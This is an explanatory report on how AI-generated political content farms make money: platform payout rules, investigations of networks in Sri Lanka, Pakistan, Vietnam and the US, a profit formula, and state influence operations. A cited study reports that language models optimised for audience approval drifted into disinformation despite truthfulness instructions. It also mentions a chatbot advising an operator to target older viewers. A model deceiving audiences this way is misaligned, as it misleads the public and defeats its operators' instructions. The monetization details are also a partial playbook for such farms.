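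To qualify for payment, a TikTok view must last at least five seconds and come from the For You page, the feed of recommended videos, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*. TikTok does not publish a fixed rate, so the available figures come from companies that sell services to creators. Soundstripe's *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?* puts the rate at $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand qualified views and assumes that about half of all views qualify. Make Influence's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program* gives a range of $0.40 to $1.50 for mostly American audiences. These are rough estimates and may be too high for some creators, since IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* reports complaints that pay fell sharply in 2026.

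TikTok's country rules exclude most of the places where investigators have found content farms. In January 2026 the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es listed eight eligible countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Brazil. Toptal, a freelancing company, adds Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia, and notes that TikTok does not publish an official list. Vietnam, India and Indonesia appear on neither list.

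TikTok also excludes advertisements, sponsored posts, photo posts and videos that incorporate someone else's from its Creator Rewards programme. When the programme opened in Mexico, business, political and media accounts did not qualify, according to Particle News' *TikTok Launches Creator Rewards in Mexico, Its First Spanish‑Language Market*. Such a rule does not restrict what personal accounts post about, so it does not exclude an operator who uses one to pose as an invented protester.

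It is unclear whether fully AI-generated videos can earn money through TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* claims that TikTok explicitly bars them and allows AI only as an aid. But Storrito is a software vendor, and TikTok's 2024 announcement of the programme doesn't mention this rule. Such a rule would disqualify almost everything a synthetic farm makes, provided TikTok could recognise it as AI-generated.

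### X and its new programme

X closed its Creator Revenue Sharing programme on 7 September 2026. According to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, members needed a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and five million impressions (showings of a post to a user) in three months.

The replacement is Original Content Rewards, which existing members could apply for from 8 September. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* still requires a subscription and 500 verified followers, along with 500,000 impressions in 90 days. The new impression threshold is a tenth of the old one, but X counts only impressions from verified users in the main feed and excludes impressions on replies.

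X pays for "qualified impressions". It counts each paying subscriber once per post, and only if at least half of the post was visible in the main feed. Views from anyone else earn nothing, so a farm on X needs an audience of paying subscribers. Creators in more than 100 countries and territories can join, including Vietnam, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and North Macedonia, but not Pakistan or Myanmar. They have to verify their identity before X pays them.

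X does not pay for copied or lightly edited material, disinformation, or posts to which users have attached a helpful Community Note. It also excludes posts that creators made or published "using automated means", though it is unclear whether that covers AI-generated pictures that a creator posts by hand. Political and government organisations cannot join the programme, but ordinary members can still earn from politics because X counts commentary on the news as original content.

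X has had a separate rule for war videos since 3 March 2026. Anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it is AI loses their pay for 90 days, and permanently after a further violation. An operator can comply by adding a label, which may barely reduce their earnings if viewers ignore labels as much as the commenters on the AI soldier videos did.

### The YouTube Partner Program

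To share in advertising revenue, a YouTube channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of watch time on its long videos in the past year or 10 million views of its short videos, called Shorts, in the past 90 days. YouTube then uses software and staff to review the whole channel, which typically takes about a month.

YouTube announced in August 2026 that it will double the thresholds for new applicants on 1 February 2027, to 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views. The more than three million existing members will keep their places, but members will need 10 million Shorts views in 90 days to keep earning from Shorts. These changes will hurt an operator who keeps starting new channels more than one with a single established channel.

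YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators. They receive 55% of the subscription money it allocates to long videos and 45% of what it allocates to Shorts. Its September 2025 list of eligible countries includes most of those where content farms are known to be based, among them Vietnam, Cambodia, Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Pakistan. YouTube has paused new sign-ups from Russia since 2022.

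YouTube's monetization rules come closest to describing synthetic content farms. In July 2026, YouTube divided its ban on "inauthentic content" into three categories, a change that Tubefilter (2026) reports as a clarification of existing rules, not a new policy. The first category is generic or repetitive content, including AI-generated videos that follow a template. The second is videos that shock or manipulate viewers just to get views, such as realistic scenes of a celebrity's death that never happened. The third is "AI Personas Related to Sensitive Topics". TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, as saying that AI also enables "content farming, and that's the stuff that we don't want to have".

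The rule on personas lists politics along with health, law and finance, but it describes a persona who poses as a human expert and gives advice. Doctor Chen, the invented physician in Taiwan, clearly falls under it. An avatar posing as an ordinary Albertan fed up with Ottawa might not, although YouTube could still refuse to pay because the videos were repetitive. These rules concern payment, so a video can lose its income and stay online, and YouTube can still show advertisements beside it and keep the money.

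### Who receives the money

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and about 60% of it went to Reels. EMARKETER, citing ABC News Verify, reports that the money went to around 16.2 million accounts. That is an average of about $185 per account for the year, or roughly $15 a month.

The mean is a poor guide to what a successful operator makes, because a few accounts can take much of the money. If, for illustration, 1% of the accounts earned $10,000 each, they would receive $1.62 billion in total, and the other 99% would average about $86 for the year. Given the totals, at most 300,000 accounts, fewer than 2% of those paid, could have earned $10,000 or more, and only if all the others had received nothing. According to Tubefilter, Meta said that the number of creators earning more than $10,000 grew by 30% in 2025 but did not say how many there were.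 It is also unclear how many people run the 16.2 million accounts, since one operator can have dozens.

Small payments matter more to people on low wages. An account that makes $100 a month would add a third to a hypothetical monthly wage of $300 but only 2.5% to one of $4,000. Pay also depends partly on where the viewers live, so an operator in a poor country with an American audience can earn close to an American rate while living on far less than an American would need. Someone in Siem Reap can therefore work full time for a sum that would not be worth an evening's work in Seattle.

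### Maldita's 550 accounts

*TikTok polarization industry*, published by Maldita.es in January 2026, identified 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of supposed protests linked to 18 countries. The videos showed Venezuelans weeping for joy in the streets, Iranians calling for freedom and Londoners marching for Palestine. They had more than 89 million views in total, an average of about 15,000 per video and 160,000 per account. Some videos reached four million views each.

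Someone who managed at least three of these accounts explained the business to the reporters. The operator picked a country in the news and used AI to make videos of marches there. The videos attracted followers, and many accounts openly asked for help reaching 10,000, the number needed for Creator Rewards. The operator could then earn money from TikTok by making videos longer than a minute, or sell the account. Since TikTok does not pay creators in most countries, some operators disguised where they lived.

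Accounts could gain followers quickly. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) describes an account that passed 10,000 followers in nine days, and the operator claimed that a strong trend could bring 50,000 in three or four days. Production cost almost nothing. The operator said one person could easily make 500 or 600 videos by getting round the limits on a free video generator.

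Most of the accounts did not yet qualify to earn from the programme. Just over 60 of the 550, about 11%, had passed 10,000 followers, and several of those had recently begun posting longer videos. Others may have been new, or their operators may have intended to sell them.

The operator said that an account could bring in "roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month", depending on how much one worked. By Soundstripe's figures, an operator needs two to five million views a month to make $1,000, if half of all views qualify and TikTok pays between $0.40 and $1.00 per thousand qualifying views. The accounts in the sample averaged 160,000 views in total across their protest videos. Even if all 89 million views had been on eligible videos, TikTok would have paid only about $18,000 to $45,000 in total, or $32 to $81 per account.

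So the claim may be true of a very successful account, or of several accounts run together, but it cannot be typical. The operator's messages also sounded like encouragement to a newcomer, so the figure warrants caution. But Maldita counted only views of protest videos, and many accounts also posted other things.

Some operators started with videos of babies, animals or tarot readings before they tried protests. On one account, Maldita found that AI-generated videos of protests in Venezuela drew far more views than those of babies. The foundation concluded that polarising content was the most effective way to grow, and that TikTok's algorithm was responsible.

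Comparing videos from one account holds the operator constant, but Venezuela was in the news, and the account may already have had more followers when it switched to protest videos. Operators also returned to non-political subjects when the news moved on, which they probably wouldn't have done if protest videos always did better. The comparison is good evidence that a protest video can outperform a baby video at the right moment, but weaker evidence that TikTok's algorithm generally favors protest videos.

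The operators' own politics seem to have mattered little. One account posted videos supporting both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election, hours apart.

### The trade in accounts

Operators can sell an account as soon as it has followers, without waiting to join a rewards programme. Some of Maldita's accounts advertised themselves for sale in their profiles, and online marketplaces list others, at prices that rise with the number of followers. TikTok's terms forbid such sales. Maldita was particularly worried that an account devoted to one cause or politician attracts people with similar politics, so someone who wanted to influence an election could buy a suitable audience at short notice, without the operator needing to know or care why.

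People also buy and sell accounts from countries where TikTok pays more. Indicator, working with the Brazilian fact-checkers Lupa, investigated a community in Brazil that runs faceless accounts, often full of AI material, and calls the business "TikTok Dark". The accounts earn money through Creator Rewards or TikTok's online shop. Self-described experts teach Brazilians to pass as creators in the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany. American accounts sell for more, and some sellers also supply the identity and tax documents needed to collect the money.

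Brazil is an eligible country, so these creators could have joined the programme honestly, but they want a foreign account for the higher pay. Operators in countries that TikTok excludes can join only through a foreign account. YouTube and X accept creators from many of those countries, so operators there have less reason to buy foreign accounts on either platform.

In Indicator's view, the gap in pay gives operators another reason to put AI slop and misinformation into American feeds. This is plausible, because operators who buy American accounts for the higher rate will want American viewers, who tend to be interested in American subjects.

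### Money from outside the rewards programmes

A farm that sells directly to its viewers needs far fewer of them. The creator of Emily Hart says he made a few thousand dollars from subscriptions and T-shirts, with an audience that would have earned little through a rewards programme. YouTube also lets channels sell memberships for a regular fee once they have 500 subscribers, half the number it requires for advertising revenue. TikTok lets creators in the United States and Canada keep up to 90% of subscription income after app-store fees, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok Increases US Creator Revenue Share to 90%*. They need 10,000 followers and a million views a month to qualify.

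Merchandise can bring in more per customer. The fake British veterans who offered flags for $200 needed very few buyers. At Soundstripe's rates, a TikTok creator would need between 400,000 and a million views to earn $200. The flag seller has to pay for printing and postage, but these cannot cost much.

Affiliate links let the operator earn money without handling goods. The operator posts a link to someone else's product, and the seller pays a commission on each purchase made through the link. This works best when the persona gives viewers a reason to trust the recommendation, as when an invented doctor recommends a health supplement.

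Other operators still rely on ads on their own websites. Silverman's investigation covered SpaceXMania, a site full of invented stories about Elon Musk and other celebrities. A representative who gave his name as Tim Lawson said it earned $500 to $1,500 a month from web ads, with more than half of its visitors coming from Facebook. Its pages were not in Meta's programme. Silverman could not find a person by that name in public records, so the figure is unverified, though someone trying to boast might have claimed more.

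This business was once more lucrative. Jestin Coler, an American who ran hoax sites for nearly a decade, told Silverman he had earned five figures a month in his spare time. Facebook has since made links less visible, which reduces traffic to such sites. Payment for the posts themselves could offset some of that loss, and Coler thought the old business might return "like overnight".

### Do the teachers earn more than their pupils?

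Many operators also make money by teaching others to run faceless accounts. Creators in several countries sell guides and courses, and Sri Lanka has an academy for this. X no longer pays for posts that are only about making money on the platform, which suggests that such posts had become common.

Teaching has a financial advantage because the teacher receives the fee whether or not the pupil succeeds. The pupil's income depends on views and on a platform's decision to pay. For example, a teacher who sold a $50 course to 40 people would take in $2,000, more than the Maldita operator claimed to make in a month. A pupil who then earned the average Facebook payment of about $15 a month would need more than three months to recover the fee.

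A teacher can make money from both using a method and selling a course on it, so the sale of a course does not show that the method fails. According to Make Influence, TikTok does not divide a fixed sum among its creators, so a pupil's success does not directly reduce the teacher's pay. The pupil does compete for the same viewers, but in a very large audience the teacher may not notice.

Nobody has published a course seller's accounts alongside those of the pupils. Judging by average payments, a seller with a few dozen pupils probably earns more than the typical pupil, though the most successful pupils may well earn more than the seller. Sellers have good reason to show only the best results, so screenshots of large payments are poor evidence of what a newcomer can expect.

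### A formula for profit

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together. For one account in one month:

profit = qVr/1000 + S − cn − dK

V is the number of views, q is the share of them that qualifies for payment, and r is the pay per thousand qualified views. S is income from outside the rewards programme. The operator publishes n posts at a cost of c each, including the value of the time spent. d is the chance of losing the account during the month, and K is the cost of replacing it, either by buying another or by spending unpaid weeks building one.

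The example below describes a TikTok account that has already joined Creator Rewards. The view count is Maldita's average per video, and the pay figure comes from Soundstripe.

| Symbol | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| n | 60 posts | Illustrative |
| V | 920,000 views | Sourced average of about 15,300 views per video, times 60 |
| q | 0.5 | Sourced estimate |
| r | $0.70 | Midpoint of a sourced range |
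| S | $0 | Illustrative |
| c | $1 | Illustrative |
| d | 0.2 | Illustrative |
| K | $100 | Illustrative |

TikTok pays 0.5 × 920,000 × 0.70 / 1000 = $322. The posts cost $60 and the expected cost of losing the account is $20, leaving a profit of $242. At $0.40 per thousand, the bottom of Soundstripe's range, the profit falls to $104, and at $1.00 it rises to $380. Five accounts like the one in the table would make about $1,200 a month, within the range that Maldita's operator described, though someone would have to produce 300 videos.

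The account breaks even when its income equals its costs. Solving the formula for V gives:

break-even views = 1000 × (cn + dK − S) / (qr)

The break-even point here is 1000 × 80 / 0.35, or about 229,000 views a month, which is roughly 3,800 per post. A farm whose videos get a quarter as many views as Maldita's average would therefore just cover its costs. A few hits probably raise that average a good deal, so many accounts may not cover theirs.

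Profit depends most on the cost per post. If each video cost $10 to make, as it might with a paid editor, the same account would lose $298 a month. At $1, another post breaks even at about 2,900 views, and at five cents it needs only 143. When posts are this cheap, an operator has little reason to hold back a weak one. However, the formula treats d as fixed, so it understates the risk that posting more will make a platform more likely to notice the account.

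Other income can also keep an account profitable. If TikTok stopped paying but left the account online, r would fall to zero and the operator would lose $80 a month. With $100 a month from merchandise or subscriptions, the same operator would still make a $20 profit.

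## Why operators who want money choose politics

In the formula for profit, a post's subject affects only V, the number of views, and S, the income from outside the rewards programme. An operator with an image generator can switch from kittens to immigration at no extra cost, so an easy way to raise profit is to try several subjects and make more of whatever does well.

### Trial and selection

In *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta recounts how the young site owners in Veles chose their content in 2016. They began with memes, general viral stories and some politics, including items about both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. Then they tried pro-Trump stories, which did far better. They also tested headlines and found that engagement rose each time they made a story a little more outrageous.

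An operator with no political opinions can end up publishing mostly political posts if those posts get modestly more views and the operator keeps adjusting to the view counts. Suppose political posts get 1.5 times as many views as other posts, and each month the operator divides the next month's posts between subjects in proportion to the views each subject just brought in. If a tenth of the posts are political at the start, 56% will be political after six adjustments and about 94% after twelve.

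In practice, views vary so much that one lucky post can lead an operator to pursue the wrong subject. A subject can also lose its advantage when the news changes, which may be why some of the TikTok operators in Maldita's investigation switched from protests back to other subjects. Operators whose pages fail tend to give up, while some successful ones teach others, so newcomers can learn that politics pays without trying anything else first.

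Language models can drift in a similar way. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimised models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. The models became modestly more successful, but their disinformation and populist rhetoric increased disproportionately, even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful. In one example, a model turned a news report of at least 78 deaths into a post that put the toll at 80. An operator who asks a chatbot for ten captions and keeps using the most popular kind is manually selecting for popularity in much the same way.

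Abrupt changes of subject are a sign of this process. PinkNews' *UK nationalists won't stop sharing unhinged AI slop* (2025) describes an account with over 14,000 followers that switched from posting pictures of the Queen to posting AI-generated "patriotic" propaganda. ISD found a page for a Mexican church that had suddenly begun posting AI-generated content against migrants in Britain.

Facebook users are used to seeing politics on pages about other subjects. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), political pages produced only 16.3% of the political posts in the study's data. Non-political pages produced 30.8%, even though just 13.6% of their posts were political. News pages produced most of the other political posts. A tennis page that starts posting about elections is therefore less conspicuous than one might expect.

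### What ranking systems reward

Most platforms keep their ranking systems secret, but X published much of its code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain how it scores a post. The software predicts how likely a user is to react in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

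In X's 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose the software estimates a 2% chance that a user will reply to an angry post about asylum seekers and a 20% chance that the user will like a picture of a cottage. The angry post scores 0.27 for replies and the cottage scores 0.10 for likes, so the angry post ranks higher even though the user is ten times as likely to react to the cottage. Weights that X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply to 5. If the weight of a like had stayed the same, the two posts would now tie.

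The formula raises a post's score only for the reactions the software predicts, not for being political or divisive. A furious reply counts as much as a grateful one, although the software also separately predicts negative feedback.

Likes and reposts are also part of the explanation. Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement and found that replies made up 33.0% of it for posts linking to low-credibility websites, against 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. The less credible posts relied more on likes and reposts, which take one click. Because the system adds all the reactions together, enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. In the researchers' simulation, changing how much each type of reaction counted did little to reduce the less credible posts' advantage, and sometimes increased it. Holding posts back until the software predicted enough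 replies or quotes worked better. The researchers judged each post's credibility by the website it linked to, so the results may not apply to a farm that posts pictures without links.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) cites earlier studies in which sensationalist, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to an opposing group, received more engagement. The evidence for toxic posts includes a field experiment, so it isn't only correlational. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US presidential election. X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did.

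Operators who want clicks evidently don't need to make people angry, because posts that stir other emotions also spread. Full Fact's *The Facebook pages using AI to flood feeds with bizarre fake stories* examined 11 accounts, ten of which had at least one manager who appeared to be in Vietnam. Their operators invented touching stories about British politicians, and more than 100 of the posts drew over 380,000 reactions. In one, Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, rescued 47 dogs by buying a failing shelter with his partner. It got 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions.

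### The Sri Lankan network

In November 2025, ISD and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism exposed a Sri Lankan network of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups aimed at the United Kingdom. The pages had more than 1.47 million followers and the groups 150,000 members. The commonly cited total of 1.6 million counts people more than once if they followed several pages.

The investigators found a small cluster of these pages while monitoring hate speech against migrants. They then used snowball sampling, following connections from the accounts they already knew to new ones. They looked for pages that followed each other, shared advertising copy, made the same mistakes in English or gave British addresses that mostly belonged to unrelated businesses. They checked each of the 128 pages and groups by hand.

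More than 90% of the pages and groups carried material about migration, nearly all of it hostile. That figure may not hold for the whole business, because the researchers were looking for anti-migrant hate and could have missed any pages the same people ran on other subjects, such as nail art for American teenagers.

The network's early connections led the investigators to Geeth Sooriyapura, a man in Sri Lanka who ran an online academy. The academy's videos featured some of the network's pages, which confirmed the link. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, which summarises the joint investigation with The Times, reports that he taught students to create pages in niches such as lifestyle, religion, nail art and politics. He said that politics consistently went viral and called immigration a "strong trigger". He told the Bureau that he targeted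 "old people", because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". When The Times approached him, he denied wrongdoing and said he only taught people how to make money on Facebook.

Sooriyapura claimed to have earned $300,000 from Facebook pages. He also showed earnings of $1,400 from one page in a month, nearly a hundred times the average Facebook payment of roughly $15. At that rate, 18 such pages would take a year to earn $300,000. This is possible for someone with a large network, but he was also selling courses, which may have given him a reason to exaggerate.

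People in the network were still working by trial and error. On the day of a large anti-migrant march in London in September 2025, the operator asked the people managing his "UK pages" to report their reach and mentioned 10,000 likes within an hour or two. A post about the march, captioned "Britain is awake", became the network's most popular, with 8.3 million views.

Fifty-six of the pages also paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms. Some of the advertisements were openly political and appeared to break Meta's rules. One called for a ban on burkas, and another showed an AI-generated picture of Winston Churchill aiming a rifle at the prime minister, Keir Starmer. A business can use political advertising to gain followers, so paying for it does not necessarily show a political motive. All the Vietnamese-linked pages in Full Fact's investigation advertised too, often with a picture of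 Farage and an invitation to press a button if you "still stand by this man".

ISD concluded that the network appeared to be purely commercial, partly because some pages occasionally posted in support of immigration. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as DiResta points out, state-driven operations also often post on both sides of an issue, and their operators may only want to deepen a division. The academy is better evidence of a commercial motive. It teaches the method to the public, along with nail art, and a government that wanted to turn British people against migrants would have little reason to do that.

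Similar pages soon covered other subjects. When the Iran war pushed up energy prices, some began posting about whether Britain should produce its own fuel again. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) identified 13 pages or groups with such posts, at least four of them managed from Sri Lanka. Sooriyapura had shown one of the 13 in a tutorial, but he denied being responsible for them. Other pages used the older format in a new country. AAP FactCheck's *AI glitches expose fake videos of Muslims complaining about Australia* covers "Australia Speaks", a page run from Sri Lanka on which an AI-generated Muslim woman asks Australians to stop bringing dogs to the park.

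### "Britain Today"

An operator can even ignore what the posts say. *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, May 2026) described a man in Pakistan who ran a Facebook page called "Britain Today". It had 192,000 followers and, he said, earned him around $1,500 a month. His posts called for all Muslims to be deported from Britain and described Muslims praying in public as an invasion. On other accounts, he shared verses from the Quran.

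He said that AI had made everything, including the page's name, but he also took protest footage from TikTok and X. He had learned the trade from YouTube tutorials and from creators he paid. One tutorial he sent to the reporters shows how to make a news video without needing to write anything or choose a political position. The presenter asks Gemini for trending news, pastes its summary of the Iran war into CapCut, a video editor that turns the text into a video, and has ChatGPT make the thumbnail.

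"I haven't even looked at what is being said in the videos," he told the reporters in Urdu, explaining that his English was poor. They doubted that he could have missed the visual clues, such as Starmer in Islamic dress at a Downing Street lectern. He also had a reason to plead ignorance to a British Muslim reporter who was asking about the harm he had done. His claim of ignorance is hard to believe, but he was probably telling the truth when he said he was doing it for the money, because a devout Muslim has no obvious political motive to tell British voters that his religion threatens them.

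The BBC reported on similar pages in the same month, and Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) summarises the findings from the television programme Panorama and the podcast Top Comment. A page called "Great British People" claimed to be in Yorkshire, but its manager was in Sri Lanka. The BBC traced connected accounts to the United States, Vietnam and the Maldives, among other places. It also found a page called "Britain Today", which Facebook's location data placed in Sri Lanka, not Pakistan. Two operators could have chosen such a generic name independently.

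Some of the creators admitted to the BBC that they mainly wanted engagement and advertising revenue. But according to First News' *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?*, two people behind AI-generated videos of burning English cities said they aimed "to inform voters". They may have meant it, in which case their motives were at least mixed, or they may have thought it sounded better than saying they wanted money.

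### Ghost creators in the United States

This business does not depend on cheap labour abroad. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the American news site Semafor, traced a network of YouTube channels to Caleb Chan, a 2025 graduate of the University of Chicago. Actors, whom Chan calls "ghost creators", posed as independent commentators and read formulaic scripts apparently written wholly or partly by a language model. One advertisement for hosts offered $26 per video.

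The videos had drawn more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments, according to Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content and worked with Semafor on the investigation. Most of the videos attacked Democrats such as Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. The titles were often more sensational than the scripts. One video had a title about Mamdani panicking over hotel closures, but the video itself claimed the opposite.

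A $26 presenter costs far more than an AI voice, but the network drew enough views to earn the fee back. If YouTube paid $2 per thousand views, for example, a video would earn back the fee after 13,000 views, though the network would still have to pay for scripts and editing. One video about Mamdani and Taylor Swift had more than 474,000 views.

Chan began to find success with political news in the months before Semafor's report. He had previously made videos about stocks, bodybuilding and geopolitics, and his company had used ghost creators to promote an AI start-up. An internal dashboard labelled the channels "anti-Dem". A business might give a product line that kind of label, but a campaigner might also use it.

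Chan first told Semafor that his company produced "in-depth commentary" and took no money from campaigns or political organisations. In September 2026, YouTube terminated 20 channels for breaking its spam policies. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), Chan then confirmed the details of the reporting but presented himself as an ideological figure who had exposed "hypocritical socialists like Mamdani". His motives are unclear. His earlier boasts about views and growth suggest a profit-driven operation, but he could dislike socialists and also want the money. He also had reason to claim a political motive because he was accused of spamming, just as the man in Pakistan, who was accused of spreading hatred, had reason to say he only wanted money.

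One presenter changed sides after his audience declined. "Felmon's Talk Show" began as an anti-Trump channel, and its video about a Supreme Court hearing drew around 129,000 views. Viewership then fell, and the channel stopped posting in May. A few weeks later the same bearded man appeared on a pro-Trump channel, "New York Reports", attacking Democrats every day. Links on other channels connected Felmon to the wider network, but Chan denied any affiliation with New York Reports, so it is unclear who arranged the switch.

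### Do profit-driven farms lean to the right?

DiResta thinks demand explains why profit-seeking operators in the United States target Trump's supporters. By her account, many studies have found that traffic to known fake-news sites, the audiences of junk-news pages on Facebook and engagement with misleading claims all skew heavily towards these supporters, often older ones. She does not say that progressives are immune. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran successful accounts that posed as Black activists in 2016, but its operators weren't trying to make a profit, whereas operators who want a profit will go where people click most reliably.

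404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* puts almost all the blame for foreign-run accounts about American politics on the platforms' payment schemes. These schemes explain why someone in Bangladesh would post about American politics. But they pay for left-wing posts too, so they cannot explain a lean to the right unless the audience or the ranking favors right-wing posts.

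Age may explain part of the difference. Chan's dashboard showed that 80% of one channel's audience was over 55, and most were over 65. Three other channels had almost identical figures. Sooriyapura also targeted older people, and so did the creator of Emily Hart, on a chatbot's advice. If older people are more likely to trust a stranger's video and also more likely to be conservative, farms would lean right even if conservatism itself made no difference. Separating the two effects would require comparing liberals and conservatives of the same age, but Chan's figures cover only people who watched attacks on Democrats.

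Operators may also choose politics because of what political audiences spend. Before the 2024 election, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) investigated four companies that sold political merchandise, often aimed at Trump supporters, and had together paid for more than 15,000 "political" advertisements on Facebook. Followers' spending matters much less to a page that earns money from views than to a merchandise seller, though it can affect what advertisers will pay to reach those followers.

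X's ranking system may also help. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, the algorithmic feed promoted right-leaning posts to users on both sides, did not significantly promote left-leaning ones overall, and showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts. But the researchers collected their data in the weeks after Trump's victory, when there may have been more right-wing material to promote. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found a weaker effect during the 2022 midterm elections. The algorithm moved politically neutral accounts only slightly to the right, and the sources they saw still fell into the "least-biased" category on average. Neither audit covers Facebook or YouTube, where most of the farms in this section earned their money.

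The known cases may also be a biased sample. ISD's investigation started with anti-migrant hate, and DeSmog, a site that investigates climate misinformation, looked for posts about oil. Semafor's reporting began with false stories that had puzzled people close to Governor Newsom, many of them about California. Investigators have less reason to look at a farm that flatters progressives if it doesn't publish hate speech or anger a governor's office.

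Not all of this political content favours the right. According to Semafor, engagement-farming accounts reshared posts supporting Tom Steyer, a California Democrat, as their own. The Vietnamese network that Lavigne and colleagues studied used one story template for politicians of opposing parties, and some of the TikTok accounts that Maldita studied showed AI-generated marches for Palestine. In Britain, some content that looks right-wing may be hostile to whoever is in government, which is currently Labour. That doesn't explain the American ghost creators, who attacked Democrats while a Republican was president.

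The heart-warming stories that Full Fact reported on suggest that the operators were choosing an audience as well as an emotion, although 11 accounts is a small sample. Most were about Farage, and the others that Full Fact named were about Rishi Sunak, a former Conservative prime minister, and politicians from Reform UK and Restore Britain, a party further to the right. The stories contain little anger, so if farms leaned right only because hostility to migrants spreads well, these stories should have been divided more evenly between the parties.

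DiResta's case is fairly strong for the American market in false news, because it draws on the behaviour of large audiences as well as the farms that reporters happened to catch. It is weaker for AI-generated political content in general. Researchers could test the broader claim by randomly sampling accounts in a revenue-sharing programme and counting how many post for each side, but they would need the platforms to supply the list of accounts.

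### Does it matter that they don't care?

A viewer sees the same video whether or not its maker believes in it. Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan of ISD said that commercial disinformation is "no less harmful" for lacking an ideological motive. After one of the Sri Lankan pages falsely claimed that Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, planned to build 40,000 homes only for Muslims, commenters called for him to be deported or hanged. Reform UK politicians also engaged with the network's posts without knowing where they came from, which gave the posts some local credibility.

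These examples show that people reacted, but not that anyone changed their mind. The commenters may have hated Khan already, and a business that looks for people who dislike immigrants will find them. Experiments on whole feeds give mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites studies run with Meta in which researchers switched users to a chronological feed, turned off reshared posts, or showed them less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

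Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable. They also began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, which may be why switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which summarises the seven-week experiment, neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

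So a feed can shift opinions on current issues within weeks, which makes it harder to dismiss the farms as harmless. But the experiment changed the whole feed, including posts by real politicians and activists, and content farms supply only part of it. To measure the farms' contribution, researchers would have to remove only farm posts from some users' feeds and compare those users' opinions with everyone else's. Even if they found no difference, the farms could still harm someone like Khan, because a video can lead a few people to make threats without changing the average viewer's opinion.

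## How states and political clients use the same methods

Governments and political groups use much the same methods as profit-driven farms, including invented experts, fake news sites and mass-produced AI posts. Some governments run these operations themselves or through their agents, while other political clients hire contractors. Political groups can also earn money from platforms' revenue-sharing programmes, and commercial creators can spread a government's themes just because those themes attract viewers.

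### States and their agents as operators

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, one operating from Russia and the other from Iran.

The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its members appear to have controlled a "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people to do its research, and that they apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the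 operators seem to have run the centre through an invented woman called "Mia Clark".

The centre's manager, like Doctor Chen, was fictitious, but its researchers were real and much of what they published seems to have been their own work. A profit-driven farm would struggle to justify the expense of original research, which takes far longer to produce than a video and earns very little from a platform.

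The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. They had it write reports on their activities for an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, but they sometimes asked it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

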